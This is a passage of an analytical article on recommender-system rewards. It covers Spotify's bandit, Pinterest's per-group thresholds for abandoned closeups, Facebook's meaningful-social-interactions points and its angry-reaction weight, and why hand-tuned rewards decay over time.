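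The reward is 1 if the user engages with any shelf on the page, for example by streaming from it, and 0 otherwise. This rule is the same for all users, and the paper mentions no minimum listening time. The system therefore combines highly personal predictions with a shared definition of success, the combination that caused trouble in the two-group example. Feijer and colleagues say that their reward concentrates on short-term engagement, and they leave long-term satisfaction to future work.

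Spotify ran an A/B test of the system against a version that matched the page to the user's last 90 days of listening. Podcast impressions led to a stream 36.6% more often, and impressions of all kinds did so 3.93% more often. Total minutes streamed rose by 1.28%, and the share of users who started a stream from the Home page rose by 1.54%. Spotify deployed it in March 2025.

These results help put the 25% from 2019 in perspective. In offline tests, the new bandit's overall accuracy for the top shelf was 7.2% better than the 90-day version's, and the live gain in listening was 1.28%. Because the measures differ, the ratio between these figures shouldn't be used to convert other offline gains into listening gains, but they do show that a large offline gain can come with a small change in how much people listen.

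The two bandits also have different jobs, since one chooses individual items and the other sets the balance between music and podcasts. The simple 2025 reward is therefore not evidence that Spotify tried group thresholds and dropped them. It is unclear whether Spotify ever used them in the live app.

### How Pinterest looked for signs that people would return

Pinterest is a site for finding and saving images, called pins. Its main page, the homefeed, shows a stream of them. Opening a pin brings up a larger view, called a closeup, along with related pins that the user can also open. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted users to return more often. Return visits are slow to measure and hard to trace to any one pin, so the researchers looked for behaviour during a visit that predicts whether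 the user will return.

Their screening study began with users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. It recorded what they did on one day, then checked whether they became regular visitors, with at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% did. The researchers combined 174 measures of behaviour, such as clicks, saves and searches, to produce about a thousand measures. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on hundreds of thousands of such days. The model scored a user who became a regular visitor higher than one who did not 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

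Several measures changed sign depending on how the researchers adjusted them. When they ranked the day's activity against the user's own history, without adjusting for how many pins she had seen, clicks on pins and light contact with many kinds of content were associated with becoming a regular visitor. When they instead divided the count of each action by the number of pins she saw that day and subtracted her typical rate over the previous two weeks, clicks and shallow browsing were associated with not returning. Saves, exploring related pins, and deep engagement with varied content stayed positive in both versions.

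For example, a hypothetical user might usually see 40 pins a day and click on two, a rate of 5%. If she sees 200 pins one day and clicks on six, her clicks triple but her rate falls to 3%. If people who scroll a lot are more likely to come back, the number of clicks will predict their return even if the clicks don't cause it.

The rate is closer to what a scoring formula uses, the chance of a click on a single showing, so a positive weight chosen from raw counts could have the wrong sign. But the change of sign is weaker evidence than it seems, because dividing by pins seen can produce one by arithmetic alone. On a day of heavy scrolling, any action that grows more slowly than the scrolling will have a lower rate. If heavy scrolling predicts return, a high rate of that action will then appear to predict that users won't return. The findings for saves and related pins are more convincing because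 they held up after dividing by pins seen.

Everyone in the study was an infrequent visitor at the start, so the study cannot show whether clicks are related to returning in the same way among people who open the app every day.

Wang and colleagues link deep engagement to returning with two observations. After a user opens and saves a pin from the homefeed, the session continues for an expected 7.80 further feed views, compared with 4.45 from the homefeed alone. People whose sessions last longer than 20 minutes also have a median return time about 2.7 hours shorter than people with shorter sessions. The researchers acknowledge that these are associations. For example, someone with a free evening and a kitchen to redecorate will save more, stay longer and return sooner regardless of how pins are ranked.

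### A penalty for views abandoned within a second

The researchers also identified a sign of disappointment, which is a closeup that the user quickly abandons. Closeups of less than a second are much less likely than longer ones to lead to a save or another strong sign of interest, and more likely to come just before the user leaves. They are also about as common as saves, so they provide plenty of data.

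Pinterest called a closeup shallow if it was shorter than a threshold and no strong action followed in the same chain of pins. It trained its ranking model to predict the chance of a shallow closeup and gave that prediction a negative weight, so pins that people seemed likely to open and abandon moved down the page. In offline tests, the researchers compared thresholds of half a second, one second and two seconds, some with the condition about later actions and some without. Very short thresholds caught too few closeups to have a reliable effect, and long ones caught too many uninformative closeups. The researchers chose a one-second threshold for all users.

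In the A/B test, the overall homefeed metrics improved, but the researchers kept measuring and found that retention and engagement were trending downwards among non-core users. Pinterest sorts people into states by their pattern of use, so daily and monthly visitors are in different states. Wang and colleagues do not give the exact boundary between core and non-core users, but core users are evidently more active.

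An average over sessions can easily hide such a loss, because active users supply most of the sessions. Suppose core users are 30% of people and account for 80% of sessions. If their sessions rise by 0.5% and everyone else's fall by 0.5%, the total rises by 0.3%, even though the change was bad for 70% of people. (These figures are invented, and Pinterest has not published its own.) Pinterest found the problem because, unlike the company in the two-group example, it could read both group membership and retention from its logs.

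### Half a second for occasional users

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers plotted the chance that a closeup leads to a later action, such as a save, click or download, against the closeup's duration, with a separate curve for each user state. The chance rises sharply at around one second for core users and at about half a second for non-core users.

A closeup of 0.7 seconds therefore means different things in the two groups. A core user who looks for that long has probably opened the pin and rejected it, while non-core users who look for that long often go on to save or click. Wang and colleagues don't explain why non-core users act after shorter looks. The argument from the curves is indirect, because the penalty applies only to closeups that no action followed. It assumes that if many looks of a certain length lead to an action, the ones that don't are probably ordinary looks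 rather than rejections. That seems reasonable, though the curves alone can't prove it.

The threshold affects the ranking through the predicted chance of a shallow closeup. In an example with invented numbers, a recipe pin scores 0.30 and a photo pin 0.25 for a non-core user before the penalty, and the weight on a shallow closeup is −2. With a threshold of one second, the model predicts an 8% chance of a shallow closeup for the recipe and 1% for the photo. The scores become 0.14 and 0.23, so the photo ranks first. With a threshold of half a second, the chances are 2% and 0.5% and the scores are 0.26 and 0.24, so the recipe ranks first. The model may be accurate in both cases, because changing the threshold changes the event it predicts.

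Pinterest then tested a penalty with a threshold of one second for core users and half a second for the rest. In a month-long experiment, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, unsuccessful sessions fell by 0.40%, and total time spent rose by 0.35%, or about 13 seconds per hour. People hid and reported fewer pins. The numbers of daily and weekly active users trended upwards in both groups.

The percentage gains are tiny, which is normal for one change to a mature system with many users. Pinterest's homefeed experiments each run on 1.5% of its traffic, and Wang and colleagues report that all their listed results are statistically significant. The table gives the results for the penalty and two other rewards they tried on the homefeed.

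| Change to the reward | Successful sessions, core | Successful sessions, non-core | Time spent, core | Time spent, non-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for shallow closeups, with group thresholds | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| Credit for actions later in the session | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Credit for content outside the user's known interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

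The credit for later actions adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommended pin, giving more weight to those that come sooner. Wang and colleagues describe no separate version for occasional visitors, yet successful sessions rose twice as much for those visitors as for core users. The credit for unfamiliar content also appears to use one definition for everybody, and both groups gained from it. So a shared reward does not always fail less active users, even at a company where another shared reward apparently did.

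### How much the group thresholds explain

Wang and colleagues conclude that thresholds for each user state work better than a uniform one, because engagement among non-core users fell with a one-threshold penalty but not with a two-threshold penalty. But after setting the new thresholds, the researchers also retuned the weights in the scoring formula with HyperOPT, a program that searches for good settings automatically. If the original penalty was simply too strong, a smaller weight might have fixed the problem even with a one-second threshold for everyone.

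In the example above, changing the weight from −2 to −0.5 while keeping the one-second threshold gives the recipe 0.26 and the photo 0.245, so the recipe ranks first, as it did with the shorter threshold. Pinterest would have needed to run four versions at the same time to separate the two explanations, one for each combination of old or new threshold and old or new weight. It ran the tests one after the other, so changes in the season, the app or the rest of the ranking system could also have contributed.

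Another possible explanation is what Pinterest's researchers call cannibalisation: the single-threshold penalty sent more people from the homefeed into related pins but reduced engagement that began elsewhere on Pinterest. They treat this as part of the problem, alongside the mismatch between one threshold and varied users. If occasional visitors depend more on search than daily users do, they could lose out because the homefeed drew activity away from search, even if the threshold suited them. No published evidence shows whether they depend on it more.

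The size of the losses is also unknown. Wang and colleagues report negative trends among non-core users but give no percentage, margin of error or date when the trends appeared. The fall could have been 0.05% or 2%. The missing date also makes the later result harder to judge, because the single-threshold test looked good at first and only longer measurement revealed the problem. The researchers tested the group thresholds for a month, which may well be long enough, but they don't say how long the earlier damage took to show.

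The curves are better evidence. They show directly that a short look relates differently to what people do next in the two groups, and this holds whatever caused the trouble in the A/B test. They also agree with Spotify's finding that the same amount of time means different things for different listeners and playlists. It is still unproven that this difference caused the fall in retention and that the new thresholds fixed it.

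The best threshold depends on where a pin appears as well as on the user. When Pinterest added a similar penalty to its ranking of related pins, where closeups typically last longer, a threshold of two seconds worked best. A core user's 1.5-second closeup is therefore acceptable on the homefeed but shallow among related pins. The related-pins penalty ignored whether any action followed the closeup. In a month-long test, it raised successful sessions by 0.14% and sessions longer than five minutes by 0.70%. Each extra threshold is another setting to revise, and a new reward definition at Pinterest used to take about three weeks to reach an experiment.

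None of Pinterest's outcomes measures satisfaction directly. A session counts as successful if the user takes at least one of several actions, including saving, searching, downloading, clicking through to another site and opening a closeup of a pin. A visitor who opens one pin, abandons it after 0.3 seconds and leaves therefore appears to have had a successful session, even though the new penalty is meant to prevent that. Clicks are also hard to interpret. The researchers report a 0.32% rise in pin clicks as one of the gains from showing people unfamiliar content, but in their own screening study a higher click rate was associated with not becoming a regular visitor.

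The fall in hidden and reported pins is a more direct sign that people were less annoyed, though only some users press those buttons. Retention is the most informative of these outcomes because it showed a problem that the homefeed metrics had missed. It doesn't show whether the occasional visitors who came back liked what they found, and Pinterest doesn't report asking them in a survey.

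## Facebook's points for interactions, 2018 to 2020

Pinterest's first penalty for abandoned closeups improved the homefeed's overall figures, but occasional users gradually left. Facebook had had a similar problem on a much larger scale after 2018, when it rebuilt its News Feed around a points system called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A comment earned more points than a like, and posts that seemed likely to earn many points ranked higher. Most of the company's worldwide measures went up. But within months MSI reduced daily use among one large group of users, and about a year after the launch Facebook's ranking team no longer thought it was effective.

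Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress in 2021. Nearly everything below about points, tests and internal findings comes from those documents, which most journalists read in redacted copies. Facebook has confirmed only some of it, such as the final weight on the "angry" reaction.

Anyone can now read part of the record. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, list the documents that Gizmodo has published, including three parts of a series of notes on the MSI metric. Gizmodo left out two other parts because they contain sensitive information about the company, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. FBarchive, a searchable collection at Harvard, holds more than 800 documents. Users need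 only a free account, according to The Journalist's Resource. Neither collection is the company's complete file, and in many of the notes employees argue for a change they wanted.

### How Facebook set the points

Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and people also wrote fewer original posts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes a data scientist as saying that teams at Facebook "never really figured out why", though they came to suspect the spread of professionally made video. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal memos, the fall in engagement was a second reason for the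 change.

The team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and wanted the points ready by the end of the year. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes a note from 21 December in which employees explain how they chose the weights in just over a month.

The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of the countries with the most Facebook users about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Who gave the feedback mattered more to people than what form it took. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The team used these answers to check its other results and to adjust how much each kind of relationship counted.

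The other results came from experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Facebook used these results to predict how many extra original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. In an invented example, if 1,000 extra comments led to 30 extra posts and 1,000 extra likes led to one, a comment would be worth 30 likes by this measure. Metz does not report the real figures. Facebook also used trial and error and a good deal of judgement to set the final scale.

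The experiments measured how feedback affects the person who receives it. But a ranking system chooses what to show readers, and a comment that encourages someone to post again may be of no value to the people who read it. In a related criticism, Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told Metz that there was no mention in the note of survey questions about the content of posts or comments. A comment counted as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so a five-word insult could count while a two-word message of congratulations would not.

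Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was based on significant research, and that the company had tested it at several strengths on a subset of users before launch. She also said MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

### Two posts scored

In the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5 points, a reply to an event invitation 15 points, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30 points. It could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people were members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. These values come from the December note. Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for an event reply, which doesn't affect the example here.

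The table uses invented counts to compare a family photo, which gets all its responses from friends, with a political post in a group, which gets them from fellow members. Responses from friends earn full points.

| Interaction | Points each | Photo: number | Photo: points | Political post: number | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
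| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 15 | 450 |
| Sum | | | 130 | | 520 |
| Multiplier | | | × 1 | | × 0.5 |
| Score | | | 130 | | 260 |

The political post scores twice as much as the photo, with fewer responses. If the people arguing were strangers to each other, it would score 156 and still outscore the photo. One long comment from a stranger is worth 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends. This seems inconsistent with the survey, in which people cared more about who responded than about how. If friends count in full, the multipliers for who responded vary by a factor of about three, while the points for how they responded vary by a factor of 30.

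The table counts past interactions, but the ranking used predicted ones, including interactions by people other than the viewer. Facebook called these "downstream MSI". According to Hagey and Horwitz, a post was more likely to appear in a user's feed if the models predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A user could therefore be shown a post because strangers would probably quarrel over it later, even if the models correctly predicted that she would ignore it.

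### India, Myanmar and nine months to the first exceptions

A November 2019 research note quoted by Metz calls MSI "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, both worldwide and in the US and Canada. But in April 2018, three months after the launch, Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android, which most phones there run. According to the note, the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries for what it called a "more balanced strategy" of MSI and video.

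Metz does not give the size of the loss, its cause or the names of the 11 countries, but the remedy is a clue to the cause. Watching a video earns no points in the published scale, so a feed that maximises points will tend to push down videos that people enjoy but don't interact with. Such a feed would be worse for users who came to Facebook mainly for entertainment, and for those who enjoyed their friends' posts as much as anyone but seldom commented on them. Ethan Zuckerman, a media researcher at the University of Massachusetts, told Metz that people in Myanmar use Facebook more as a news service than as a network of friends. A reward for personal conversation would suit them badly too.

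Whatever the cause, within nine months Facebook had stopped relying on the same balance of points for every country. Like Pinterest, Facebook could see from its own records which group each user belonged to and whether they came back.

The "haha" reaction was a different case because its meaning varied. In a December 2019 note, an employee explained that people in Myanmar take "haha" as an insult on posts that are not jokes. Every reaction counted for 4 points at the time, so twenty people who used "haha" to mock a serious post added 80 points to it, as much as 80 likes.

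Lowering the weight of "haha" in Myanmar would have been a crude fix, since people there presumably also use it on real jokes. The problem also existed outside Myanmar. In a news report on the leaked notes, the Brazilian site Canal Meio quotes an internal report from July 2020 about "civic" posts, Facebook's term for posts on politics and public affairs. The more "haha" reactions a civic post had, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. "Haha" was also the most common reaction to these posts. Facebook therefore needed different weights for "haha" by subject as well as by country.

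### Rising metrics and unhappy users

Facebook's tests in August 2018 seem to have gone well. Hagey and Horwitz report that MSI slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz reports that the November 2019 note lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both accounts could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, but they may conflict.

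Data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that same summer, and many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the heavy weight on comments and reshares outweighed that benefit. Satisfaction and the company's metrics had therefore diverged within half a year of the launch. At least part of this mismatch was probably there from the start, before anyone had had much time to adapt to the new formula.

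In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to the app, and thought that ranking public content better would do more. According to the note, the dynamics of the feed change constantly. The note clearly shows that the company found its reward had stopped increasing visits, but it doesn't prove that the meaning of comments had changed. The most discussed posts may already have been at the top, where further optimisation could achieve little. The team was also judging MSI by visits, and a reward can stop increasing visits while remaining just as good a guide to what users value.

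### How publishers and parties responded

A reward also changes what people post if they depend on it for an audience. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was spreading best. One post mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the formula. But in November Facebook's researchers found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. They then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found the same pattern.

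Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but that in the end "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

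These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have reason to blame an algorithm for their tone. A Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021) compares them with an analysis by Dominik Batorski of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender. He found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, whereas the mix had been more even before. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had already turned negative in 2015 after losing elections, and the main page of the other, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. Batorski studied only official pages, and much of the political fighting happens elsewhere. His analysis is stronger evidence that the incentive changed than that the two largest parties responded to it.

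Other outside evidence has the same weakness. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began in autumn 2017, before the change and during the clashes over Catalan independence. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports on US researchers who compared local party pages on Facebook and Twitter. By autumn 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen on Facebook but not on Twitter. That makes a general swing in politics a less likely explanation, though one of the researchers, Kevin Reuning, said they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) studies later changes by comparing Facebook reactions to news posts with reactions to posts from shops, sports leagues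 and streaming services.

Facebook's spokespeople responded that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushes anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their adverts next to angry content. Neither reply addresses the narrower finding of Facebook's own researchers, that parties and publishers believed the formula rewarded attacks and that some acted on that belief.

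### The "angry" reaction from 5 points to zero

Facebook added the reactions "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" in February 2016. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 each was worth five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it shows that a post made a stronger impression. Facebook also tended to set high weights on new features that it wanted people to adopt, and the weight for live video could reach 600. Some weights were therefore partly promotional, and were a poor measure of how much a signal revealed about users' satisfaction.

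According to Canal Meio, an employee asked colleagues before MSI launched whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with controversy. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a story about one political figure punching another would get angry faces and so perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues answered that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote "engagement bait".

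The table shows the weight at each stage and the points for two invented posts. Both have 100 likes, but one also has 60 "angry" reactions and the other has 60 "love" reactions.

| Period | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" | Points for the "angry" post | Points for the "love" post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 400 | 400 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 340 | 340 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 190 | 190 |
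| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 220 |

The first two cuts reduced the influence of all reactions, but the two posts still scored the same. Facebook did not score anger differently from love until the last step, nearly three years after the employee's question.

Merrill and Oremus report no finding that prompted the cut to 4 in 2018. The research they describe begins in April 2019, when an employee reported collecting evidence that political figures were "weaponizing" anger, though he and his colleagues admitted they didn't have much yet. That month Facebook also introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of "angry" reactions, but it is unclear from the documents where it was used or what it achieved. By November a study had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news than on other posts about politics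 and health.

Those labels describe the quality of the posts, not how users felt about them. In December 2019 a researcher pointed out that when a user asked for a "dislike" button, Zuckerberg had replied in public that people could use the angry face. Anyone who took this advice was asking to see less of something, but the formula counted the click as four likes and showed them more of it. The true weight for these users was negative, though it may well have been positive for someone who was angry about an injustice and glad to have heard of it. Employees also pointed out that posts that arouse anger can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Maghakian and colleagues later simulated this kind of ambiguity using Facebook data on reactions to news.

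A proposal circulating by July 2019 would have cut the value of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. Another, from late 2019, would have made "love" and "sad" worth four likes, because they seemed safer. Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. One staff member explained that "the voice of caution won out", because the company did not want to pass judgement on different emotions. But giving them all the same weight also passes judgement, because it treats an angry face as just as good a sign of value as a heart.

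Further research found that users consistently disliked "angry" reactions to their posts, whether from friends or strangers. In 2020, Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points each. By July, a proposal to cut "angry" to zero was circulating. According to the proposal, the communications department was consulted on whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. The company approved zero in September. "Haha" and "wow" went to 1 and "love" to 2. For "sad", Merrill and Oremus give 2 and Canal Meio gives 1.

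After the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, but were just as active on Facebook. If so, the company could have cut the weight years earlier without losing activity. However, Merrill and Oremus give no figures, and the cut was part of a larger revision. Facebook also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments, which had earned as much as 15 likes. The published accounts do not separate the effects of these changes.

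### What the critics of the coverage got right

Merrill and Oremus's headline contrasted five points for anger with one for a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that "love" had the same weight as "angry", and that readers could easily miss this and conclude that Facebook had deliberately promoted rage. Techdirt is right about the equal weights, but it wrongly says that Facebook cut only "angry" to 4 in 2018. Merrill and Oremus state that all the reactions kept equal weights, which matches the notes of 2019.

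The Cato Institute added that "angry" was the rarest reaction. According to a 2020 Facebook document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At 5 points each, "love" would contribute 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion, so "love" had far more influence across the whole site.

Although "angry" reactions are rare, they can still decide which posts come first where they are concentrated, and Facebook's research found them concentrated on the worst civic and health posts. Cato also argued that the less common reactions deserve a higher weight because they show stronger interest. Twitter's original rule also gives rarer actions more weight, because it makes each action contribute about equally to the score. Applied to these counts, with likes at 1, it would give "love" a weight of 5.7, close to what Facebook chose,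 and "angry" a weight of 147. But how often people use a reaction doesn't show whether they want more of the posts that prompted it.

### Judging a repair by the reward it would repair

Other parts of the formula counted for more than reactions, and the bigger problems were harder to fix. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but a post that started with a billion points would still rank at the top of any feed.

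Facebook's integrity team, which works on the quality of content, concentrated on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. In her account of the briefing, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". If the fault lies in the points, MSI is a poor test of the change, because removing posts that earn points by provoking people will lower the total, and a more effective change will lower it further.

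Facebook (2021) told the US Senate in written answers in April 2021 that its process was holistic and did "not turn on any single goal or metric". It said a change that raised both engagement and problematic content would not count as a success. The civic and health change fits that description better than the reported reply to Stepanov does. In August 2021 the company announced it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

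Courts have since heard evidence about what the metric was for. In February 2026 Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who had analysed Twitter's formula, testified in a New Mexico case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. He said Meta used "meaningful social interactions" to track engagement and that the term misled users, according to Hughes (2026) in *For Meta, 'meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*. In March the jury found against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. The verdict concerned children's safety and misleading statements, not the 2018 points, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. In another trial, in August, jurors saw a 2023 chat in which an employee named Wynter called the algorithm "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement", according to MLex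 (2026). Wynter also testified that Meta had made surprising progress against harmful content in 2024.

The New Mexico case went on to a second phase before a judge. In May, a computer scientist asked for an order requiring Meta's recommendation formula for minors to give safety as much priority as engagement (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta's Algorithm Needs Revamps, Judge Hears In $3.7B Trial*). Such an order would require Meta to use a different reward for that age group.

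## Why a reward that once worked stops working

Facebook revised its points several times between 2018 and 2020, and its ranking team decided in early 2019 that the points had stopped increasing visits. Maghakian and colleagues think hand-tuned rewards in general "could easily become obsolete within a few years time", because the ways people show what they like change along with the people and the software. They make this claim in passing, to explain why software should learn the reward instead, and do not measure how fast rewards go out of date. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, likewise thinks that a single reward that works for everyone forever "is unlikely to exist", but his experiment, a simulation of recommenders in a small artificial society, doesn't test this.

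Reward decay is the growing mismatch between an unchanged reward and user satisfaction as conditions change. Possible causes include new kinds of users, a redesigned app, a retrained prediction model, producers who adapt to the formula, and the recommender's own success in raising the reward. A reward can also go out of date for a company when the company's aims change, even if the reward suits users as well as before.

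### New users

In the two-group example, a shared weight of 0.68 on comments puts item 1 first for everyone. Compared with ignoring comments, this gains 0.014 per impression for group A and loses 0.082 for group B. If B supplies a share *s* of the traffic, the average gain is

0.014 × (1 − s) − 0.082 × s = 0.014 − 0.096s

When B has 10% of the traffic, the average gain is 0.0044, so the company adopted the weight. Suppose the service then grows fastest among people like B, and their share reaches 20%. Although no user has changed her behaviour and every prediction is still right, the same weight now produces an average loss of 0.0052. The gain becomes a loss when B's share passes about 14.6%.

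If the company recalculated the weight at that point, it would get 0.56. This is below 0.625, the weight at which item 1 starts to outrank item 2, so everyone would get item 2. The old weight was wrong for B's members from the first day, and the only change is that there are now more of them.

An A/B test may not reveal the change. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They warn that short experiments include too many highly active users and miss people who don't open the app during the test or who join later. Suppose B has grown to 20% of accounts, but only half its members open the app in the week of the test, while everyone in A does. B then makes up 11% of the people in the test. That is below 14.6%, so the test shows a gain from a weight that does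 harm when every account counts equally.

Some changes are temporary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025), a paper on Pinterest adverts, lists the lack of seasonal adjustment among the faults of manual tuning. Someone who clicks on toys in December may be buying a gift, so a weight on clicks that suits November could be wrong in December and suitable again in January.

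### A changed interface

As an invented example, suppose a video app plays a video only when a user taps it, and users value 60 of every 100 videos played. The designers then make videos start automatically as users scroll. Plays rise from 100 to 300, but users value only 20 of the extra 200. The chance that a user values a played video has fallen from 60% to about 27%, so a weight set in proportion to that chance should fall by more than half. But the formula will still give every play the old weight, even after the prediction model soon learns to forecast the new plays accurately.

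Pinterest had to set a longer threshold for abandoned closeups among related pins than on the homefeed, which is some evidence that the right threshold depends on where in the app a pin appears. This compares two parts of the app at the same time, not one part before and after a redesign, but a redesign that changed how long people normally look at a pin would presumably change the right threshold too.

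A company can also change how it records a signal. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, gives examples of changes a team has to keep track of. In one, the software logged an input incorrectly for a few days in September. In another, a new log format requires different code for an input before and after 1 November. Users did nothing different in either case, but anyone who tuned a weight on data spanning either change would be mixing two signals under one name.

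### A retrained model

Suppose the company has lowered the weight on a comment to 0.56 to allow for B's growth, and item 2 ranks first for everyone. Engineers then retrain the comment model, and all its predictions come out 20% higher. The formula multiplies each prediction by the weight, so this has the same effect on the ranking as raising the weight by 20%, to 0.672. That is above 0.625, so item 1 returns to the top with a score of 0.217 to item 2's 0.213, even though nobody has changed the formula.

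The new predictions may be too high, or the old ones may have been too low. The second case is more awkward because the new model is better. If engineers chose the weight by experiment while the old model was running, the weight compensates for that model's errors. Sculley and colleagues describe this problem for any system that takes its inputs from another model. Such a system becomes adjusted to the errors in its inputs, so correcting them without notice can make it work worse.

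This probably happens often, because companies update models and weights at different rates. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, a paper from Pinterest, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) say that engineers frequently refresh a ranking model's data, inputs and calibration but often keep the shared weights fixed for a long time. Weights tuned on earlier data can then be out of date for the current model and traffic.

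Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing a model's predictions with what users go on to do, which catches some of these errors. If the new model forecasts 12 comments per 100 impressions and users write 10, the engineers know something is wrong. But if the old model had the error, the new model passes the check while the ranking gets worse. The check also misses the growth of group B and the videos that start by themselves, because the predictions are correct in both cases.

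Twitter originally set its weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score. Reapplying that rule would cancel a general rise in predictions. If predicted comments rose by 20%, for example, the weight on comments would fall by a sixth. But the weight would fall by the same amount if people actually commented more, whether or not their comments still meant the same thing.

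Thresholds have the same weakness as weights. An email filter that blocks everything scoring above 0.9 will block more if a retrained model gives higher scores. Sculley and colleagues suggest having software choose the threshold using examples held back from training. That works for spam because people can label a message as spam or not, but nobody can label the correct weight of a comment.

### Producers who learn the formula

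Once producers know which signals count, they can work on those signals instead of on the content. Milli and colleagues include this in their model of one user and two competing producers, one of whom has the item that the user values more. The recommender's prediction of each signal for producer *i*'s item is the sum of four parts:

y(i) = v(i) + b(i) + ξ(i) + e(i)

*v* is the item's true value to the user, and *b* is a bias that makes the user more or less likely to give this signal on this item than *v* alone would suggest. *ξ* is the random error in the prediction, and *e* is the producer's effort to provoke the signal, for example by writing a misleading headline to get clicks. Each producer tries to maximize its chance of ranking first minus ½Ae², so a signal with a large *A* is hard to fake. Milli and colleagues call such signals strategy-robust.

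With two producers, there is provably only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither producer would want to change alone. At this equilibrium, both producers make the same effort, and their effort on each signal is proportional to *w*/*A*, the signal's weight divided by its cost. If clicks and likes have the same weight but likes cost four times as much to fake, producers put four times as much effort into clicks.

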